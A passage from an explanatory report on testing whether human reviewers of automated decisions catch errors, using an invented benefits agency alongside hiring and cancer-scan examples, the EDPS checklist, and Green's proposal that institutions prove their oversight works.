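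The agency can hide the first official's decision, the system's output, or both from the second official. Hiding only the first decision shows how consistently officials review flags, and hiding the output as well shows how much the flag influences them. Suppose officials find that 65% of flagged claimants were paid correctly when they don't know about the flag, but only 45% of the same claimants when they do. The flag has changed their decisions, but the agency still needs to find out who was overpaid to learn whether those decisions got better or worse.

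### Sampling approvals as well as overrides

Organisations often examine overrides because they are exceptions. At the benefits agency, this would show that 93% of Ruth's overrides were right and 70% of Tom's. Tom would get the same rate by cancelling flags at random. Missed errors can't appear in this sample, because they are all among the approvals.

| | Overrides that were right | Approvals that were wrong |
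|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2,100 of 2,250 (93%) | 1,400 of 2,750 (51%) |
| Tom | 1,575 of 2,250 (70%) | 1,925 of 2,750 (70%) |

Complaints have the opposite gap, because they can reveal missed errors but not false overrides.

To estimate Ruth's catch rate, the agency could thoroughly check 100 of her approvals and 100 of her overrides, chosen at random, and scale the results up to her full totals. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, so if her catch rate were 60%, the estimate would fall between roughly 55% and 65%. This method is more precise than inserting 100 errors, and it uses real cases. But at two hours per file, it would take 400 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to review all the flags.

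The result depends on how well the checkers recognise errors. If they recognised just half of the errors among Ruth's approvals, they would estimate that she had missed 700, and her catch rate would appear to be 75% (2,100 of 2,800). Checkers who can see her decision may tend to agree with it. Checkers may also have a document that the claimant sent weeks after her decision, and blame Ruth for missing evidence she never had. The agency can avoid this last problem by keeping a copy of each file as it was when she decided.

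Sampling also becomes less useful as the system improves. If only 2% of outputs were wrong, a sample of 100 approvals would contain at most about two errors. The agency would need thousands of files to measure the catch rate, so inserting errors would become more practical.

### Timing the review

Most case-handling software already records when someone opens and closes a file, so timing is the easiest test to run. It is most informative when the times are extreme, as with Cigna's doctors, who reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

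Above that minimum, time is a poor guide to whether a review catches errors. Airport screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless, and still find most test images, because everything they need is in the picture. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision. Those who received a plain recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds, and their accuracy was not significantly different. An official may also leave a file open while she answers an email. If managers set a minimum time, she may wait before she clicks "approve".

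Comparing how long the same person spends on different decisions may be more useful. If an official spends 15 minutes on each flag that she cancels and 20 seconds on each that she approves, she probably looks closely only when something catches her eye. The agency should then check more of the quick approvals, but it can't assume they were wrong, since some files may contain clear proof of an overpayment.

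### Comparing outcomes with and without review

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so that together they do better than either could alone.

To test whether review reduces harm, the agency could randomly choose 1,000 flags for Ruth to review and leave another 1,000 unreviewed. It would record whether each claimant's payments would have stopped, but keep paying everyone until investigators had established whether the flags were correct. On average, the unreviewed flags would have caused 700 wrongful stops and the reviewed ones 280. Ruth would also have cancelled about 30 correct flags. Because the agency would choose the flags at random,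 differences between the claimants in the two groups would not explain the result.

Comparing one period with another is easier but less reliable. HMRC appears to have wrongly suspended a smaller share of claimants in its 2024 Child Benefit pilot, when staff checked tax records first, than in the 2025 rollout. The early check probably helped, but HMRC also changed its staffing and its standard of evidence between the two, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the check.

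Even a randomised comparison can give a reviewer too much credit. Tom would prevent 315 of the 700 wrongful stops without reading the files, because most flags are wrong. The agency could get the same result without paying him if software cancelled 45% of flags at random. It should therefore compare its officials with random cancellation at the same override rate, as well as with no review. Compared with random cancellation, Ruth prevents 105 more wrongful stops per 1,000 flags and makes 105 fewer false overrides.

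### What the EDPS checklist asks organisations to record

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, includes versions of most of these tests. The EDPS wrote it to help EU institutions assess themselves and does not intend it as a formal test of legal compliance.

| What the EDPS lists | What the agency would still have to decide |
|---|---|
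| Measures such as the error detection rate and override frequency | What rates are acceptable, and whether to measure false overrides too |
| Regular inserted anomalies, with the accuracy and speed of each response | How many to insert and how difficult to make them |
| Independent review of high-stakes decisions by more than one person, with rates of agreement | Whether the second person may see the system's output |
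| Analysis of all overrides | How to find the errors among approvals |
| A sample of decision logs, for example 10%, covering positive and negative outcomes | Whether to sample approvals and overrides separately, and how to establish the truth |
| Average reaction time | How fast is too fast |
| Periodic tests of how people decide without the system | What to do if they decide better alone |

The EDPS adds that organisations should insert anomalies only when this doesn't harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. The agency would therefore have to make sure that a test file never stopped anyone's payment.

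The checklist sets no minimum catch rate. A single minimum would not suit every system, because a 60% catch rate leaves 1,400 wrongful stops when 3,500 flags are wrong, but only 40 when 100 flags are wrong. Without any minimum, however, an agency could measure everything on the list, find that its officials catch 5% of errors, and still satisfy every item about measurement. It would at least have to report the 5% to its managers, since the EDPS also wants them to receive the results regularly.

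The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. Even a perfect official would have to cancel 70% of the benefits agency's flags. By this standard, the agency should improve the system before using it, however well its officials review the results.

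## Choosing a check to fit the grade

A stopped benefit, a rejected job application and a scan that a system wrongly reads as normal do harm in different ways, so a check that suits one may be nearly useless for another. A simple model helps to show why. Let T be the number of days until someone corrects the error, d the loss on each of those days, and R whatever nobody can restore afterwards. The loss from one error is

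L = d × T + R.

T depends on observability and downstream checks, because someone has to notice the error and someone with the power to correct it has to agree. R depends on reversibility and usually grows with T.

The claimant at the invented benefits agency received her $900 payment 24 days late. If each day without the money causes her $13 of hardship, and her late fee and interest (R) come to $85, her loss is 24 × 13 + 85, or $397. If the agency had paid her after two days, before the rent was due and before she had to borrow, R would have been zero and her loss $26. The $13 is an assumption, and people could reasonably put it much higher, so the model is better for comparing checks than for estimating hardship in dollars.

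### Three decisions, graded

The table grades each decision as if nobody reviewed it, so that the grade can show which review it needs.

| | Stopped benefit | Rejected job application | Scan wrongly read as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily loss (d) | Hardship from the first missed payment | Lost pay, from the day the job would have started | Nothing that the patient notices |
| Days until corrected (T) | Weeks if the claimant objects, otherwise indefinite | Usually nobody ever corrects it | Months or years |
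| Permanent loss (R) | Rises in steps, for example on the rent date | Jumps when the employer hires someone else | Rises as the disease progresses |
| Observability | Good | Very poor | Poor |
| Later checks | Appeals, which few people use | Hardly any | The next routine scan, or symptoms |
| Severity | Moderate, but high for people without savings | Moderate to high | High |
| Most useful check | A person with outside evidence, before the payment stops | A check of random rejections, before the employer fills the post | A second reader who can't see the system's answer, before the result goes out |

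The application and the scan both score badly on observability, but for different reasons. The patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and symptoms or another scan will eventually show which. This happens late because a patient who has just been told the scan is clear has no reason to complain. The job applicant learns at once that she was rejected, but nobody ever finds out how well she would have done in the job.

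A reviewer who looks at a scan again can find the error itself. Rereading a job application can correct a plain mistake, such as a degree that the software failed to read, but it can't show who would have been the best employee. Before filling the post, the employer can learn more by interviewing a few applicants chosen at random from those the system rejected. If several turn out to be strong candidates, the system probably underrates others like them.

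Canada's rule for high-impact cases would require a person to have the final say on any of these decisions that scored high enough. But that person would need a telephone to check the benefit decision and an unmarked image to check the scan.

A later check also depends on how much of its uncertainty the first system passes on. In a health insurance example from *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), an AI system assigns a 70% probability to digestive disease or muscle pain and 30% to three serious causes. If the doctor's imaging request includes only the codes for the two likelier causes, the insurer's system never receives the 30%. Even if it receives all the probabilities, it may refuse the request if its rule is to approve imaging only when a serious cause is more likely than not. Similarly, if a system estimates an 8% chance of cancer but the scan report reads "normal", the next doctor has no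 reason to look again.

### Following the 3,500 wrongful stops

Suppose the agency's system stops each payment as soon as it flags the claim, and an official reviews the file two weeks later. She catches 60% of the wrong flags, so she restores 2,100 of the 3,500 wrongly stopped payments and leaves 1,400 stopped. If appeals correct 8% of those, another 112 people get their money back, and 1,288 never do.

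Suppose also that a successful appeal takes six weeks after the official's decision, and that each claimant should have received $225 a week for 26 weeks after the flag. The model then gives a loss of $267 for a claimant the agency repays after two weeks and $813 for one it repays after eight. For a claimant it never repays, the $5,850 in missing payments becomes part of R, and the loss is $8,301.

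| Arrangement | Repaid after a gap | Never repaid | Total loss to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,212 | 1,288 | $11.3 million |
| Twice as many appeals | 2,324 | 1,176 | $10.5 million |
| Payments continue until the official decides | 112 | 1,288 | $9.9 million |
| The official catches 80% instead of 60% | 2,856 | 644 | $6.1 million |
| The official catches 80% and payments continue until she decides | 56 | 644 | $5.0 million |

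Better review helps most because, at the start, the people whom the agency never repays suffer about 94% of the total loss. Appeals alone would cut the number never repaid to 644 only if more than two-thirds of the 1,400 appealed. Continuing payments until the official decides doesn't change how many people lose their money for good, but it means 2,100 others never miss a payment.

The order would change if wrongful stops were shorter. Suppose everyone whose wrongful stop the official missed could reapply and start receiving money again two weeks after her decision, though without back pay. Continuing payments until she decides would then save claimants about $1.4 million, while raising her catch rate to 80% would save them only about $0.8 million. Before deciding where to spend money, an agency therefore needs to know how long its uncorrected errors last.

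The calculation also assumes that appeals work as well on the errors the official missed as on any others. If appeals aren't independent of her review, they will correct fewer than 8% of the remaining errors.

#### What the improvements cost

An official who catches 60% of wrong flags also overturns 150 right ones, so 150 overpaid claims continue. The agency could raise the catch rate to 80% by telling her to cancel more doubtful flags, but she would then overturn about 366 right ones. Even if each of the extra 216 cost the public a full 26 weeks of payments, the total would be about $1.3 million, compared with the $5.2 million claimants would save. Better evidence would let her catch more errors without overturning as many right flags. Spending ten more minutes per file calling employers would take 833 hours and cost about $37,500.

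If the agency continues payments until the official decides, it pays 1,350 overpaid claimants for two more weeks. This costs at most $607,500, some of which the agency may recover, and saves claimants about $1.4 million. The cost rises with the delay, so if a backlog stretched the two weeks to ten, the agency would pay out about $3 million.

Encouraging more appeals is the cheapest improvement. If each appeal takes two hours, 140 more would cost $12,600 in staff time and save claimants about $840,000. The agency would also have to pay for letters or calls that persuade people to appeal, and for appeals by overpaid claimants who lose. The agency could combine these improvements. It would probably do the most good with the first $50,000 or so by splitting it between appeals and telephone checks.

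### When reviewers can't do the job

If an organisation can't give reviewers the evidence, time or authority they need, it can still change what the system is allowed to do, rather than add another signature.

#### Automating only favourable outcomes

*AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may queue cases for people to examine but "may not reject anyone on its own". Under that rule, the benefits agency's system would let 95,000 claims through and a person would decide the other 5,000. Any remaining wrongful stops would be the officials' mistakes, though the flag might still influence them. The system would still miss the 500 overpayments, but these do no direct harm to claimants unless the agency later demands the money back.

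The rule works less well when places are limited. If software picks ten of 300 applicants for interview, it has in effect rejected the other 290. Putting a case in a queue can also amount to refusing it, if nobody ever gets to it. With medical scans, the favourable result is the dangerous one, because a system allowed to report "normal" without human review can send home a patient who has a tumour. The harmful error isn't always the one that sounds like bad news, so an organisation has to ask which outcome does harm when it is wrong.

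#### Delaying the effect

A delay protects people when waiting does little harm. An employer can hold its rejections for a week while someone checks a sample, and hardly any applicant will be worse off. The benefits agency can keep paying while an official reads the file, at the cost already described. A hospital can't wait as long, because the patient's disease may progress before a second reader checks the result. It could send urgent cases to the second reader first, but only if it can tell which cases are urgent.

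#### Adding a blind second reader

Suppose a hospital's system misses nine cancers in 10,000 scans. In the mammography experiment in which the AI missed cancers, detection rates were 71% without AI and 39% with it. At those rates, a doctor who read the scans without seeing the system's answer would find about six of the nine, while a doctor who saw the answer first would find three or four. Both readings take the same time, so the hospital would find two or three more cancers by having the doctor read the scans before seeing the system's answer.

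A blind reader also adds false alarms. If either the doctor or the system can call a woman back, more healthy women will have further tests, and someone has to settle the disagreements. That is often justified when the error is as severe as a missed cancer. It would be harder to justify for a job application, where a second recruiter may share the first one's prejudices and nobody can tell afterwards which of them was right.

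Hiding only some of the system's answers is less reliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld the predictions most likely to mislead clinicians and asked them to decide alone. This partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But when the system told clinicians that it was withholding a prediction, they missed significantly more conditions that were present, possibly because they took the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. If a scan is wrongly read as normal, the error is a missed condition, so a hospital should test such a system for missed cases as well as overall accuracy.

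In their paper on AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues mention a softer version, in which users choose whether and when to see the AI's output. This keeps their skills in use, but it leaves that choice to people who may be in a hurry. A hospital that wanted independent readings would have to require the delay.

#### Checking rules instead of cases

People can also review the rules a system follows and let it decide individual cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this approach to donated kidneys. An auditor reads each rule the system has learned and decides whether to follow it, do the opposite or leave the cases it covers to a person. Under a hypothetical audit policy, 17,471 of 20,181 kidneys (86.6%) would still qualify for an automated decision, and people would decide the rest.

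When only one of two models had approved a kidney for automation, the audit sent 27% or 39% of cases to people, depending on the model. When both had approved, the totals imply a share of about 10%. These figures indicate how much work such an audit might save, but they don't measure whether patients would do better.

Ghanem argues that when there are many actions, approving each one catches fewer errors than letting a system act within firm limits and auditing a sample. Ghanem bases this on older research about complacency and reports no direct comparison. For the argument to apply, the action should be reversible and someone should already have measured an independent check. Marking a benefit payment for suspension could meet the first condition if the payment itself continues, but sending a patient home because of a scan result could not.

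An auditor who reads rules can remove a group of errors at once, such as every flag based on a single unconfirmed wage record. But a sound rule still gives the wrong answer when the record is false, and an auditor can't tell that the record is false by reading the rule.

#### Blocking irreversible actions in advance

Some errors leave nothing for a later check to save. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make this argument about AI agents. Both work for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They multiply the size of a harm by 1 − ψ, where

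ψ = P(someone detects the harm in time) × P(someone can remedy it once detected).

If no remedy exists, the second probability is zero. ψ is then zero too, and even perfect detection doesn't reduce the harm.

Nagaraj and Lee then ask whether review and the ability to undo actions can keep the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions within a set limit. In their example, an irreversible action costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions. Even if all other sessions cost nothing, these would make up 59% of the worst 1%, and the average loss would be at least 0.59 × $50,000, or roughly $30,000. With a limit of $2,500, no amount of review is enough, and the organisation has to take away the agent's ability to perform the action. The cheapest acceptable arrangement in the example makes 99% of such actions impossible.

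The result depends heavily on the assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result is "not a universal law" and weakens if reviewers can block some of these actions. If reviewers blocked a share q, the minimum average loss would fall to about (1 − q) × $30,000, so they would have to block at least 92% before the $2,500 limit could possibly be met. The theorem also assumes that the effects of review and reversal on other harms are fixed and known, and it considers only a limited list of possible attacks. All the numbers are illustrative.

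In a separate simulation in the paper, review can stop some irreversible actions, but about 66 in every 100,000 sessions still end in one. An organisation that ran a million sessions a year would have about 660 such sessions, so a failure rate that sounds small can be unacceptable when the harm is permanent.

The assumption that review can't intercept the action fits an agent that makes a payment as soon as it decides to, but not the benefits agency if an official has to approve each decision to stop benefits, because she can catch an error before it takes effect. The agency could still apply the principle to its most harmful actions by not letting its system start collecting a debt on its own, as Michigan's could.

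#### Leaving the decision to people

An organisation can also decide not to automate. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, proposes a test to run before making that choice. The expected net benefit of automating a role must first be at least 15%. The organisation then scores four dangers from 0 to 1 and stops at the first that reaches 0.70.

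| Danger | If the score is 0.70 or more |
|---|---|
| Loss of expertise that nobody has written down | Keep the human role |
| Less ability to cope when systems fail | Keep the human role |
| Regulatory exposure | AI acts and a human supervises |
| Loss of public trust | AI assists and a human decides |

A role that passes on all four scores can still fail if their weighted average is 0.60 or higher. In one stylised example, approving loans in the UK scores about 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so a human supervises the AI.

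The test is useful because it lets an organisation decide against a system before buying one. But the laboratory's staff agreed the weights among themselves, and the scores mainly describe risks to the organisation. The effect on a customer counts only as one part of regulatory exposure. Wrongly refusing a borrower would hardly change the score if the borrower never complained and no regulator heard about it. In the loan example, the test's remedy for a danger is also to add a human supervisor, with no evidence that the supervisor would catch any errors.

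### Making institutions prove that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) objects to the habit of adding a person and treating the problem as solved. He reviewed 41 laws, policies and other documents that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these documents expect of them, and that requiring them to try makes flawed systems look safe.

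Some of the requirements also contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that never changes a decision is pointless.

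He proposes that an agency should have to make its case in two stages before it uses an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. In the first, it writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the rest, whether the agency may use the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

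| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Where people make the main decision, the algorithm may assist them only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit. If people will oversee the algorithm, the report must include evidence that they can do so. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, followed by monitoring once it is in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

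On this grid, the benefits agency's system belongs at the top left, because whether someone was overpaid is mostly a question of fact and 70% of the flags are wrong. Green, like the EDPS, would want the agency to improve the system before relying on officials to correct it. Hiring usually needs much more discretion, and the employer can't easily show that its system is trustworthy. A well-tested scan reader could belong at the bottom left, where too much human involvement may make decisions worse. But Green wants stricter proof when errors do more harm, so a hospital would need very strong evidence before letting the system report "normal" on its own.

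#### Cost and delay

Getting such proof from a randomised comparison of 2,000 of the agency's flags would cost $180,000, because establishing the truth takes two hours per flag, or 4,000 hours in all. That is little compared with the millions its claimants could lose. For a town that flags 50 claims a year, a study like this would be out of proportion to the stakes, and 50 claims would be too few to show much. Green's proposal partly allows for this because it applies only above some level of stakes, and early tests with members of the public are fairly quick. Small agencies could also share results, though he notes that local arrangements affect how staff respond to algorithms.

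The harm from a delay depends on what the system would have done in the meantime. If the benefits agency waited six months, about 675 overpayments that the system would have stopped would continue, at a cost of roughly $304,000, but the agency would also avoid 1,750 wrong flags. A hospital could lose more by waiting. If a system would help its doctors find six more cancers in every 10,000 scans, six patients would go without a diagnosis for every 10,000 scans the doctors read before approval. A regulator could reduce this loss by letting the hospital run the system as an extra reader during the trial, with no power to clear a scan.

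Public approval can fail in the same way as human review. A council that receives 30 long reports a year may approve them unread, which gives the agency another signature to cite. Green's process offers some protection because the reports are public, so opponents and journalists can read them even if the councillors don't.

#### The errors of people who decide alone

The hardest objection to Green's proposal is that it keeps human decisions as the default in doubtful cases without requiring them to pass the same test as algorithms. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If officials working alone would wrongly stop 2,000 payments a year, and a system would wrongly stop 1,400 even after human review, rejecting the system would harm 600 more people.

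Green's experiments answer much of this objection, because they are meant to show whether the algorithm improves on what people already do. A system that made poor human decisions better would pass. He also says that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its procedures in other ways. The objection still holds when an experiment can't show whether people or the algorithm decide better. In hiring, an employer may never find out whether its recruiters or its software rejected more good candidates. The choice between them then depends on which is the default, and an applicant rejected by a recruiter has no more evidence that the decision was right than if the software had rejected her.
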